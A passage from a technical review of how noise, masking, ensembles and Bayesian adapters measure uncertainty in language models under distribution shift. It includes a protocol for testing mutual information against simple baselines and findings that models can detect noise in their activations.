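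Other models also add outside knowledge, which noise cannot do. When Mistral-7B was tested with one other model, the gain on TriviaQA was larger if the second model was bigger and more capable. Some of the benefit therefore comes from checking the answer against a better-informed source. The paper warns against using noise-perturbed copies of one model in place of different models, because nearly identical copies will agree even when the original is wrong. Using models from different developers still does not detect an error that all of them share.

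### Results by type of task

| Task | Activation noise | Head masking | Squared gradient | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics in steps (GSM8K) | Gains 2.1 to 6.7 points | – | – | Small gain |
| Common sense, multiple choice (CSQA) | Gains 1.0 to 3.0 points | – | – | – |
| Answer in a supplied text | – | Ties or beats semantic entropy in 10 of 12 cases | – | Large gain on CoQA |
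| Recalled facts (TriviaQA) | Gains 0.0 to 1.9 points | No better than the answer's probability | Near chance | Moderate gain |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | – | – | Small gain when combined with the aleatoric score | Small gain |

Perturbing a single model helps most when the model has to work out the answer or find it in a text, and least when it recalls a fact. This is possibly because a faulty calculation or a misread passage involves intermediate steps that a small change can disrupt, whereas a false fact may be stored as firmly as a true one. The evidence for this pattern is indirect, because no experiment compares all the methods on the same tasks and models. Some of the differences may also come from how each method compares answers. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues compare only the final numbers, while the cross-model method compares the meaning of whole responses and can therefore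 treat two correct solutions with different reasoning as disagreement.

The results also come from small and fairly old models. The largest model in the activation noise experiments is Llama-2-13B-chat, from 2023, and the Qwen3 models used for head masking date from 2025. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the most capable models in any of these tests, and only the cross-model method used them. Llama-2-7B-chat gets about 76% of the GSM8K questions wrong, so detecting its errors is a different problem from finding the rare mistakes of a model that solves nearly all of them. The gains show no consistent trend with model size. From Llama-2 7B to 13B, the gain from noise fell from 4.6 to 2.1 points on GSM8K but rose from 1.0 to 1.7 on TriviaQA.

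## Evidence on unfamiliar inputs

No published experiment appears to test whether adding activation noise to a language model produces a larger spread on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Liu and colleagues tested whether noise helps to flag wrong answers on GSM8K, CSQA and TriviaQA, but they scored each dataset separately. Comparing the scores across datasets would not show whether unfamiliar inputs increase the spread, because the researchers tuned the noise size α for each dataset, and a larger α usually raises mutual information (MI) whatever the questions contain.

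The head-masking experiments have the same limitation. Kim and colleagues used questions with and without a source text and measured how well the score ranked errors within each set, but they did not measure whether the score was higher in one set than in the other.

The available evidence comes from methods other than activation noise: dropout, separately trained models, Bayesian adapters and distance from stored activations. Each differs from it in ways that could change the result.

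### Randomness in a mixture-of-experts router

The closest experiment is in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which uses Granite-3.1 3B Instruct, an IBM language model. Some of the model's layers contain several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores.

One version of the method applies dropout to the hidden state entering the router, using 35 different masks that each switch off 5% of the values at random. Like activation noise, the masks change hidden activations and not weights, but they affect only the choice of experts, and the router is first fine-tuned with dropout on.

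The model was fine-tuned on OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of elementary science questions. The test was whether each uncertainty score was higher for questions from MedMCQA, a medical entrance exam. These are the AUROCs for telling the two sets apart:

| Router | Entropy of the final prediction | Uncertainty measured at the router |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no randomness | 0.762 | 0.679 (entropy of the expert choice) |
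| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.786 (variance of expert scores over the masks) |
| Learned noise, independent for each expert | 0.844 | 0.835 (predicted variance) |
| Learned noise, correlated between experts | 0.853 | 0.844 (predicted variance) |
| Learned temperature | 0.812 | 0.512 (predicted temperature) |

The variance across dropout masks is higher on the medical questions and separates the two sets well above chance. It adds little in practice, though, because ordinary entropy from one run of the original model, without any masks, gives an AUROC of 0.762.

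The higher values of 0.835 and 0.844 come from versions whose score is a predicted variance rather than disagreement between runs. In these versions, a small network learns during fine-tuning to predict the variance of the noise added to each token's expert scores. The learned temperature also sets an amount of randomness for each token, but it performs at chance. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* attributes its unreliability to unstable training, in which the temperature often collapsed.

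Medical exam questions require expert knowledge, so they are harder than elementary science questions as well as less familiar. A score that responded only to difficulty would also separate the two sets.

The same work measures how stable the choice of experts is by adding Gaussian noise directly to the router's input, but only on OBQA. It compares the experts chosen with and without noise by their Jaccard similarity, the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The original router averaged 0.650, which corresponds to keeping roughly 79% of the chosen experts. Activation noise in a mixture-of-experts model can therefore change which parts of the network run, as well as the values that pass through them. Nobody seems to have tested whether these switches become more frequent on unfamiliar inputs.

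### Dropout and ensembles in translation

Older tests on translation models gave more encouraging results. In *Wat zei je?* (2020), Xiao, Gomez and Gal trained a German–English transformer with dropout and kept dropout on during translation. They scored each source sentence by how much its sampled translations differed, using (1 − BLEU)² for each pair. BLEU measures overlap in words and phrases. The score identified Dutch sentences given to the model in place of German ones, even though the two languages share many words.

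Malinin and Gales tested ensembles on translation and speech recognition. They found that measures of disagreement between ensemble members were generally better than total uncertainty at detecting inputs from another domain. Part of the reason is that a translation model may copy a sentence that is in the wrong language instead of translating it. Each copied word is easy to predict, so the entropy stays low even though the translation is useless.

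These results support the idea that spread can rise with shift, but the models were trained on a known set of sentence pairs in two languages. Dutch was unfamiliar to the German–English model but is probably familiar to a large model trained on web text. The dropout model was also trained with dropout, whereas a language model gets activation noise only after training.

### Separately trained language models on specialized text

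More recently, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied ensembles of public models of four sizes, trained on the same corpus with different random seeds. They compared the models' disagreement on ordinary web text with their disagreement on four specialized kinds of text: music in ABC notation, molecules written as SMILES strings, chess games, and proofs in the Lean language. Average disagreement was higher on the specialized text, and can be several times higher on such data. It still fell as a power of model size, but the rate could differ between domains.

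The spread between the models' predictions equals the loss that pooling removes, so a higher average spread means that the models make more errors that the other models can correct. On specialized text, two smaller models sometimes outperform one larger model with the same total number of parameters. The extra disagreement is therefore connected to missing knowledge and is not just noise in the estimate.

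A higher average does not mean that the score can identify individual unfamiliar inputs. Suppose every passage of web text has a spread of 1, as do 95% of chess passages, while the other 5% of chess passages have a spread of 10. The average for chess is then 45% higher, but the AUROC for telling a chess passage from a web passage is only 0.525. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report averages for each domain, which are compatible with good detection or with almost none.

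The mix of easy and difficult tokens could also raise average disagreement. In a separate analysis, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues grouped tokens by the entropy of a fixed model's predictions. As model size increased, disagreement fell more slowly on high-entropy tokens, so these tokens account for a greater share of the disagreement in larger models.

Suppose the spread is 0.01 nats at every easy token and 0.10 at every difficult one, whatever the kind of text. If 30% of tokens in web text are difficult, the average is 0.037 nats. If 80% of tokens in chess games are difficult, the average is 0.082, more than twice as high. Averages over long passages would separate the two kinds of text almost perfectly. But a familiar kind of text that is equally hard to predict, such as a list of telephone numbers, would score as high as the chess games. Comparing tokens of equal difficulty across domains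 would show how much of the increase is not explained by difficulty.

Length can have a similar effect. For three pairs of Qwen models, disagreement dropped substantially over roughly the first 16 tokens of context, then changed relatively little up to 32,768 tokens. A reference set of long articles and a shifted set of short questions could therefore differ in spread because of length alone.

### Bayesian adapters

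Adapters let researchers estimate a posterior for a large model while treating only the adapter weights as uncertain. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large with LoRA adapters, then fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights. They treated each logit as a linear function of those weights, so the Gaussian posterior gave a Gaussian distribution over the logits. They could then sample logits and calculate MI without running the network again.

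One experiment tested whether mutual information (MI) was higher for texts from another task. For three models that classify the sentiment of reviews, the unfamiliar inputs were news articles from the AG News dataset. The average AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81 for training sets of 64 to 4,096 examples. For a model that classifies news by topic, the unfamiliar inputs were film reviews, and the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.90.

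This is the most direct evidence that mutual information (MI) from a language model can flag individual shifted inputs. It does not show that MI is better than simpler scores, because the comparison leaves out the fine-tuned model without a posterior. That model has no MI, but its ordinary entropy would have been a useful baseline.

The experiment also isolates the effect of the posterior's width. All the compared versions used the same fine-tuned model and differed only in the prior precision λ, which controls how far the adapter weights can plausibly lie from zero. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate λ before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors. If rₙ is the error on example n and gₙ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weight update, then for two different examples:

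E[rₙ rₘ] ≈ θ gₙ·gₘ

θ is the variance of each entry in the update. The same update shifts all the predictions, so examples with similar gradients should have errors in the same direction, and θ can be inferred from the strength of this tendency. For a fixed adapter rank and scale, λ is inversely proportional to the square root of θ.

On the sentiment tasks, this λ gave a higher AUROC than one chosen on held-out data in 30 of 34 runs. It gave a higher AUROC than one chosen by marginal likelihood, a standard Bayesian criterion, in all 34. On the news task, choosing λ on held-out data gave an AUROC 0.01 to 0.02 higher, and marginal likelihood did best with 4,096 examples.

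Changing the posterior's width can affect the ranking here because it also changes the posterior's shape. In a Laplace approximation, the variance in each direction is roughly 1/(c + λ), where c measures how strongly the training data constrain that direction. Suppose c is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. At λ = 1, the second variance is about 50 times the first, but at λ = 100, it is only about twice as large. A high λ therefore makes the variance depend much less on how strongly the data constrain each direction.

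A Bayesian adapter can improve detection of unfamiliar inputs for reasons other than disagreement between its samples. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) trained adapters on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and used paraphrase pairs and film reviews from two other datasets as unfamiliar inputs. Standard LoRA often assigned near-certain probabilities to its answers and separated the datasets relatively poorly. B-LoRA-XS, which learns a posterior over a small set of adapter weights, separated them best. The paper attributes this partly to Bayesian learning and partly to the restriction to a small subspace, which improved detection through the aleatoric component, so some of the gain appeared in the mean entropy rather than in MI.

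Other adapter studies instead test calibration under shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) trained adapters on OBQA and tested them on other science questions and on four subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. It measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Its method had the lowest error on computer science, law and health, at 11.1, 16.5 and 12.9 points. On engineering, its error was 20.4 points, compared with 12.8 for a Laplace approximation fitted after training. The Laplace approximation was also better calibrated on OBQA and on the more similar science questions.

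A score can have low calibration error and still fail to detect the shift. If a model is right 70% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar questions and assigns 70% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the two sets apart.

### Distance from reference texts

A program can also measure unfamiliarity directly, as the distance between a new input's activations and those of a reference set. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this for summarization and translation models in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They accurately detected inputs from other domains using distances between embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent a text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average −log p per token, was a poor detector but was still useful for predicting output quality,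 especially when combined with the distance.

GAPA combines distance with MI by computing MI from variances that grow with distance from the stored activations. Bergna and colleagues attached it to Llama-3.2-3B, stored activations from the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103, and tested whether it could tell new WikiText-103 passages from the web pages in OpenWebText. They averaged MI over the tokens in each passage. They removed special tokens and the unusual spacing around WikiText's punctuation, which would have revealed the source.

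Bergna and colleagues compared GAPA's epistemic score with the best result that ordinary entropy could reach by rescaling the logits. They chose the temperature with the highest AUROC on the test passages themselves, which gives entropy an unfair advantage. GAPA's score still did better once it used about 1,000 or more stored centres. It also did better with 50 neighbours per lookup than with fewer, and it worked best in the later layers and clearly worse in the middle of the network. These results are averages over five runs with 512 sequences each.

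GAPA's score therefore contains information about the source of a passage that a single temperature cannot extract from the model's entropy. This limit does not apply to perplexity, which also depends on which tokens appear in the passage and so could identify the source better than entropy at any temperature. The comparison omits a plain distance to the stored activations, so it is unclear how much MI and propagation through the network add to the distance that GAPA starts with.

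A Laplace approximation on the last layer, fitted to the WikiText-103 training set, did no better than chance. Bergna and colleagues found that its estimate of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the data constrain the weights, was close to zero. The fitted posterior would therefore have stayed close to the prior and contained little information about WikiText. This result suggests that activation noise may also do poorly, because its distribution contains no information about the training texts.

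Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that OpenWebText is probably familiar to Llama. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can detect a change from a chosen reference set, which is useful for monitoring an application, and not that the score rises where Llama lacks knowledge. If activation noise failed this test, that would not show it is a bad measure of epistemic uncertainty, because when both kinds of text are familiar to a model, its sampled predictions need not disagree more on one than on the other.

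### Mutual information in image classifiers

The best evidence for using MI to detect unfamiliar inputs comes from image classifiers. In Hofman and colleagues' tests, for example, MI performed slightly but consistently better than summed variance.

Bergna and colleagues also tested GAPA and several older methods on small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They used each dataset as the unfamiliar inputs for the other. The table gives the AUROC for total entropy, then for MI:

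| Source of variation | Trained on digits, shown clothing | Trained on clothing, shown digits |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.923, 0.944 | 0.850, 0.911 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.936, 0.962 | 0.863, 0.938 |
| Laplace approximation, all layers | 0.971, 0.971 | 0.909, 0.970 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 0.924, 0.924 | 0.850, 0.716 |
| GAPA | 0.963, 0.976 | 0.941, 0.993 |

The all-layer row uses an approximation that captures some of the correlations between weights. MI usually did better than total entropy, and by a larger margin on the clothing classifier. But when only the last layer varied, MI did much worse than entropy on that classifier. Every row uses the same formula for the score, so the difference comes from how the models vary. Toure and Stephens likewise found that the sampling method mattered at least as much as the measure. A good result for MI with an ensemble is therefore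 only weak evidence about how MI performs with activation noise.

Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a source of variation closer to activation noise. Each unit in their networks chooses at random, with equal probability, between its usual nonlinear function and an alternative, so every run uses the same weights but transforms the activations differently. On a small regression problem, the predictions varied more outside the range of the training data, as they should, but also where the training data were noisy. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues describe the result as combined uncertainty, without separating the two sources. Unlike a language model with activation noise, their networks train with the random choices, so the weights can adapt to them.

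### Why spread may not rise far from the data

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to doubt uncertainty scores on unfamiliar inputs. It studies classifiers that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. An input that keeps moving away from the data in one direction eventually remains in a single region, where the difference between two logits grows in proportion to distance and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The paper proves that common uncertainty scores, including those that average over several models, then stay at a fixed level of confidence in areas with no training data.

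This problem especially affects methods that add noise to hidden activations. In the outermost region, the noise shifts the logit difference d by an amount that does not grow with distance, so the spread of the predictions falls as the input becomes less familiar. If the shift has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example of saturation, moving roughly twice as far out, from d = 4.6 to d = 9.2, cuts MI from about 0.0012 nats to about 0.00001 nats.

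Weight noise behaves differently because it changes the rate at which d grows. If that rate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across draws, about 2.3% of draws have a negative rate, and their probability for the opposite answer approaches 1. MI then levels off at about 0.11 nats instead of vanishing.

The theorem does not apply directly to current language models. Their inputs are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an input cannot move arbitrarily far in one direction. Normalization between layers also limits the size of the activations, and the Llama models use SiLU instead of ReLU. A language model may still be confident on an unfamiliar input, in which case additive noise produces little spread.

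There is also experimental evidence that stability under small changes often repeats what confidence already shows. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, altered images in six mild ways, such as rotating or blurring them. They measured how often a classifier kept its answer and how much its confidence changed. Their analysis starts with the margin γ, the gap between the two highest logits. If Δ is the change in the logits, the answer can change only if:

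γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

For another answer to overtake the top one, its logit must gain at least the margin γ on the top answer's logit. The difference between two coordinates of the logit change Δ is at most √2 times the length of Δ, so that length must be at least γ/√2. With two classes and a top probability of 0.99, the margin is 4.6, so the logits must move by at least 3.2. The proof does not depend on what causes the change, so it also covers greedy answers under activation noise.

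Consistency can therefore add information about errors only if wrong answers move more than right answers with the same confidence. On unaltered images with similar margins, they barely did, and the size of the movement had an AUROC of 0.515 for errors. Across 201 evaluations, the consistency score detected errors less well on average than the highest class probability in every family of models. For one large group of classifiers, the deficit was 0.057, and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

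Consistency helped when the confidence was misleading. It detected errors better than the margin did on photographs with added visual noise, though this gain did not extend to kinds of shift absent from training. It also detected adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, with an AUROC of 0.83. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.37 because the classifiers were usually more confident on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it, but many fewer of the attacks then succeeded.

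Some shifts leave the individual inputs looking familiar. In Kalita and Singh's tests on retinal scans, classifiers gave many wrong answers that stayed the same under every change, partly because the classes occurred with different frequencies in the training and test sets. Correcting for these frequencies removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency. Questions whose answers have changed since a language model was trained are a similar case.

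### Whether unfamiliarity is the right target

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to using a model's uncertainty to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label a picture of an airplane if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Its confidence concerns the choice between cat and dog, not whether the picture belongs with the training data. They argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove this mismatch. They also object to using distances in a network's features, since an input can be far from the training examples without coming from a different source, and an input from a different source can be close to them.

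The objection applies to several of the language experiments. When a sentiment classifier receives a news report that a company's profits have tripled, "positive" is a reasonable answer, and plausible models may well agree on it. A test of unfamiliarity would still count the resulting low MI as a missed detection. For an obscure question in a familiar format, high MI may be appropriate, but the same test would count it as a false alarm.

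This is a reason not to judge a measure of missing knowledge by its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it is a weaker reason to ignore unfamiliarity altogether. An operator may want to know that users have started asking about a new subject even while the answers are still right, and distance from past inputs is a natural way to detect that. For deciding which answers to trust, it matters more whether the spread identifies errors among the shifted inputs, which few of these experiments measure.

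### Conditions tested so far

| Source of variation | Reference set and shifted inputs | Did the score rise with the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation noise, language models | None | Untested |
| Attention-head masking, language models | None | Untested |
| Dropout in a router, Granite-3.1 3B | Elementary science; medical exam questions | Yes, but little better than ordinary entropy |
| Dropout, translation model | German sentences; Dutch sentences | Yes |
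| Separately trained language models | Web text; music notation, molecules, chess, Lean proofs | Yes on average; detection of single inputs not reported |
| Laplace approximation on LoRA adapters, RoBERTa-large | Reviews; news articles, and the reverse | Yes; not compared with ordinary entropy |
| GAPA, Llama-3.2-3B | Wikipedia articles; web pages | Yes, relative to the stored texts |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation, Llama-3.2-3B | Wikipedia articles; web pages | No, at chance |
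| Dropout and ensembles, image classifiers | Digits; clothing, and the reverse | Yes, and MI beat total entropy |
| Last-layer Laplace approximation, image classifier | Clothing; digits | Yes, but MI did much worse than total entropy |
| Small changes to the input, image classifiers | Clean images; adversarial images | Yes |
| Any of these methods, language models | Facts up to the training date; later facts | Untested |

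## Testing whether the measure tracks a given shift

Activation noise is untested under distribution shift, so a team that wants to rely on mutual information (MI) computed from it has to run the test on its own model and data. The calculation is short, and most of the work is setting the noise fairly and ruling out other reasons for a difference in MI between the two sets of prompts.

### Name the reference set and the target

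Start by writing down which prompts form the reference set, how the shifted prompts differ from them, and what a high score should detect. Each target needs its own comparison:

| Target | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Shifted prompts | Reference prompts |
| Wrong answer | Shifted prompts answered wrongly | Shifted prompts answered correctly |
| Missing knowledge | Questions whose answers are absent from the training data | Similar questions whose answers occur there often |

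Pooling the reference and shifted sets to test how well a measure detects wrong answers is misleading. Suppose each set has 200 prompts, and the model gets 10% wrong on the reference set and 50% wrong on the shifted set. A score of 1 for every shifted prompt and 0 for every reference prompt would detect wrong answers in the pooled set with an AUROC of 0.74, even though it can't distinguish right from wrong answers within either set.

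Testing for missing knowledge is easiest with a model whose training data are public, because a search can show whether a fact occurs there. For other models, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the perplexity of a statement to estimate how unfamiliar it is, after checking this measure on the OLMo models and their public training data. Its main findings stayed the same with n-gram counts (how often short word sequences occur). Counts are safer here because perplexity is calculated from the same predictions as entropy and MI.

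It helps to describe the shift by what changes, not only by the name of a dataset. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets from different sources can contain the same shortcuts, which are superficial patterns that let a model answer without doing the intended task. It also helps to vary the amount of shift, if possible. Bergna and colleagues did this by rotating images through increasing angles. For a shift to later facts, one could use questions about events one, six and twelve months after the training data end.

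Set aside a second shifted set of a different kind, and do not score it until every setting is final.

### Choose the noise size on reference data alone

The first step is to divide the reference set into a tuning part and a test part. The next is to increase the noise size α in steps on the tuning part and choose the largest value that keeps changes in accuracy and average loss within tolerances fixed in advance, for example one percentage point of accuracy and 0.01 nats of loss per token.

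Accuracy and loss are both necessary checks. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the tolerance. Using the same questions with and without noise reduces this error, but accuracy still misses any damage that leaves the top answer unchanged, which loss detects. The loss should be calculated for each draw and then averaged, because averaging the predictions first can cancel errors that the noise created.

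The rule favours the largest acceptable size because very small differences between draws are hard to measure. Another team can reproduce the resulting size, but it is not the width of the posterior.

Kim and colleagues set the strength of their head masking in a similar way, without labels. Earlier pruning studies had found little loss when up to a quarter of a layer's heads were removed. They therefore chose a masking rate of 15%, the highest rate at which at least 95% of masks remove no more than 8 of the 32 heads.

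A noise size chosen for one model or set of layers does not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues used an α of 0.05 in the upper layers but only 0.005 when they added noise to every layer. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) measured the largest standard deviation of zero-centred noise at which each of eight models still answered at least 95% of very easy questions correctly. It ranged from 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B. These limits may be too high for harder questions.

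### Choose the number of draws

Score the same tuning prompts twice with independent noise draws, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Increase the number of draws until the correlation passes a limit set in advance, such as 0.95. A standard formula predicts how many draws this will take. If two estimates correlate at r, estimates with k times as many draws should correlate at about:

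kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If two repeated estimates with 10 draws each have a correlation of 0.80, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that it should rise to about 0.89 with 20 draws and 0.94 with 40. The formula assumes that each score is an average of independent parts, which is only roughly true of mutual information (MI). Repeating the estimates with more draws would test the prediction.

Kim and colleagues scored 500 CoQA questions five times, each time with 40 new head masks. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.96 for plain MI and 0.98 with the discount for near-synonyms. For semantic entropy with ten sampled answers, it was 0.94.

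The conclusion can change even when the ranking is stable. On SQuAD, the two sets of head masks led to different conclusions although their scores correlated at 0.95. A final result close to the threshold is therefore a reason to repeat the whole test with new draws.

### Score both sets and add simple baselines

Generate one greedy answer to each prompt without noise, then calculate every score on that answer. Besides MI, calculate:

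1. the average token entropy from a single run without noise;
2. the negative log probability of the whole answer;
3. the distance between the prompt's embedding and those of the reference prompts.

The distance should be calculated from the tuning prompts only. If the stored embeddings include the test prompts, every reference prompt has a distance of zero from itself and the AUROC is far too high. The entropy of the averaged noisy predictions is unlikely to be a useful extra baseline, because its rank correlation with ordinary entropy was between 0.967 and 0.995 in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

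Evaluators should decide in advance that a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, and should not reverse the score if the AUROC falls below 0.5. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports such a case on hate speech. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644, but a distance score based on the same features had 0.444. The distance score therefore ranked the unfamiliar texts as slightly more normal than the reference texts.

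Distance from the centre of the reference set can have an AUROC below 0.5 when the shifted set has a different centre but is more tightly clustered. Suppose one feature is normally distributed in the reference set, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and is always 1 in the shifted set. Distance from 0 has an AUROC of 0.38, because most reference prompts lie further than 1 from the centre. Ranking by the feature itself gives 0.69.

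### Control for length, difficulty, format and cleaning

Answer length alone can produce an apparent shift effect. On a spam dataset, the AUROC of one out-of-distribution score fell from 0.919 to 0.530 after Saghir matched the texts by length. A random split of one dataset does not expose this problem, because both parts contain the same difference in length. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, therefore recommends a second dataset and a test that controls for length.

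Answer length can also weaken a baseline and make MI look better by comparison. When Kim and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, 28.5% of the answers were blank. Wrong answers averaged 7.0 tokens and right ones 12.7, and using the answer's probability to detect errors gave an AUROC of only 0.47. Checking for blank answers and comparing answers of similar length can help reveal this problem.

Comparing average entropies is not enough to account for token difficulty. Suppose one answer has an even choice between two tokens and nine certain tokens, while another has ten tokens with an entropy of 0.069 nats each. Their average entropies are the same. But if each uncertain token is a choice between two options and the noise has the same small effect on the logits, the first answer has about twice as much MI. Comparing individual tokens of similar entropy avoids this problem.

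A reference set might have multiple-choice questions about bank accounts, while the shifted set has free-text questions about crop insurance. Writing questions on both topics in both formats separates the effect of prompt format from that of topic. If MI averages 0.02 nats for multiple choice and 0.06 for free text on both topics, the difference comes from the format.

Text cleaning can leave cues such as stray spaces or end-of-text markers, which Bergna and colleagues filtered out before comparing Wikipedia with web pages. Researchers can check for other cues by running half of the reference prompts through the program that prepared the shifted set, then testing whether MI distinguishes the two halves. The AUROC should be close to 0.5 if the program leaves no cues that affect MI.

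### Match on entropy and test for added information

MI and ordinary entropy often rise together, so a high AUROC for MI may add nothing to what one run already provides. Matching tests this directly:

1. For each shifted prompt, find the unused reference prompt with the closest single-run entropy and a similar answer length.
2. Discard the pair if the entropies differ by more than a limit set in advance, such as 0.05 nats.
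3. Check that entropy no longer separates the sets.
4. Count the share of pairs in which the shifted prompt has the higher MI, with ties counting half.

This share is the matched AUROC. It has the same scale as the ordinary AUROC but compares each shifted prompt only with its own partner.

A second test uses all the prompts to compare two logistic regressions. The first predicts the target from entropy, answer probability and length, and the second also includes MI. The test compares their AUROCs on prompts that neither model used for fitting. If the target is unfamiliar input, the coefficient of MI must also be positive, because adding MI can raise the AUROC even if MI falls under shift.

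Kim and colleagues ran this kind of test for wrong answers with Qwen3-4B. Adding their head-masking score to entropy and answer probability raised the AUROC by 0.020 on BabiQA and 0.018 on CoQA, but lowered it by 0.001 on TriviaQA.

Questions from the same source should stay together, both when splitting the data and when calculating intervals. The roughly 8,000 CoQA questions in those experiments came from only 499 stories, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence. To calculate an interval, one can repeatedly draw stories at random with replacement and compute both scores on each sample.

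### An invented example

Suppose a team tests 200 reference prompts and 200 shifted prompts, and the target is unfamiliar input. All the numbers here are invented:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy from a single run | 0.77 |
| MI from activation noise | 0.78 |
| MI after matching on entropy | 0.55 |

The first two values each have a standard error of about 0.023, so their difference of 0.01 is no evidence that MI is better. Matching leaves 120 pairs, and the shifted prompt has the higher MI in 66 of them. The 95% interval for the matched AUROC is about 0.46 to 0.64, which includes the chance value of 0.5.

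The team can conclude that MI is higher on the shifted prompts, and that this test found no clear information in MI beyond entropy. A single ordinary run detects this shift as well as many noisy ones. MI may still be related to missing knowledge, because missing knowledge may have raised the entropy too, and matching removes whatever the two scores share. The interval is also consistent with a modest benefit from MI that a larger test might detect.

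If the shifted prompt had the higher MI in 84 of the 120 pairs, the matched AUROC would be 0.70, with an interval of about 0.62 to 0.78. This could happen with the same AUROCs before matching if MI and entropy were only weakly related within each set. MI would then contain information about the shift that entropy lacks, but that information might still concern style or format.

Interpreting MI as epistemic uncertainty would require two further results. First, MI should stay low on unfamiliar prompts that the model has the knowledge to answer, including those with several right answers. Second, adding the missing fact to a prompt should lower MI, and lower it more than adding an irrelevant passage of the same length. For example, adding the archive record to the skirmish prompt should lower MI more than adding an equally long record of a different battle.

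### Recognizing a failed test

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Noise too small | MI is near zero on every prompt in both sets |
| Noise too large | MI is high on every prompt, including easy reference questions |
| Size tuned on the shifted set | The gain disappears on the second shifted set |
| Saturated model | Many errors have high confidence and low MI |

Near-zero scores can also come from saturation, in which case the noise still moves the logits. If the logits barely move, rounding may be removing the noise. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that can store 10 and 10.0625 but nothing in between, so adding 0.026 to an activation of 10 leaves it at 10.

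Tuning on the shifted set can produce an apparent gain by chance. With 200 prompts in each set, an uninformative score has an expected AUROC of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.029. If a team tries six noise sizes and the results are independent, the best AUROC will average about 0.54. Results from neighbouring sizes are usually correlated, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

The easiest way to find saturation is to grade the shifted answers with the lowest MI. If many of them are wrong, the score is missing confident errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows how confidence can mislead under shift. On familiar data, checkpoints with lower perplexity had better classification scores (a correlation of −0.94), but on out-of-distribution data the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the best out-of-distribution accuracy had one of the worst perplexities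 and one of the lowest entropies, so low entropy did not indicate good probabilities.

### Models can recognize the noise

Noise is a neutral probe only if it tests the model's knowledge without giving the model anything else to respond to. Experiments by Fornasiere and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it does. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. At every layer, they applied either dropout or Gaussian noise to the attention and MLP outputs for the tokens of one sentence, then asked the model about it.

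When asked which of two sentences in the prompt had been perturbed, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more once the noise was strong enough, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. At strengths where the models could locate the noise, they still answered at least 95% of easy questions about the sentences' topics correctly, so the noise was not simply attracting them to the perturbed sentence.

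When given a single sentence without noise, each model reported a perturbation at most 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise tested, most models reported one at least 95.9% of the time. Olmo3.1-32B rarely did, although it could locate the noise when given two sentences to compare.

Naming the perturbation was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate for both dropout and noise as the strength increased. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards answering "dropout", and identified noise only 14.5% of the time even at the highest strength. When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it identified noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labelled examples in the prompt.

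Fornasiere and colleagues also tested whether the models were just choosing the less probable sentence. For most models, the second sentence was more probable with the perturbation than without it. They suggest that models may detect how far the activations lie from their usual range, but they did not test this.

These results mean that noise can leave accuracy unchanged without being neutral. All eight models could detect the noise over a range of strengths at which they still answered easy questions. The rule for choosing α could select a value in that range, so some of the spread might be a response to unusual activations instead of a sign of missing knowledge.

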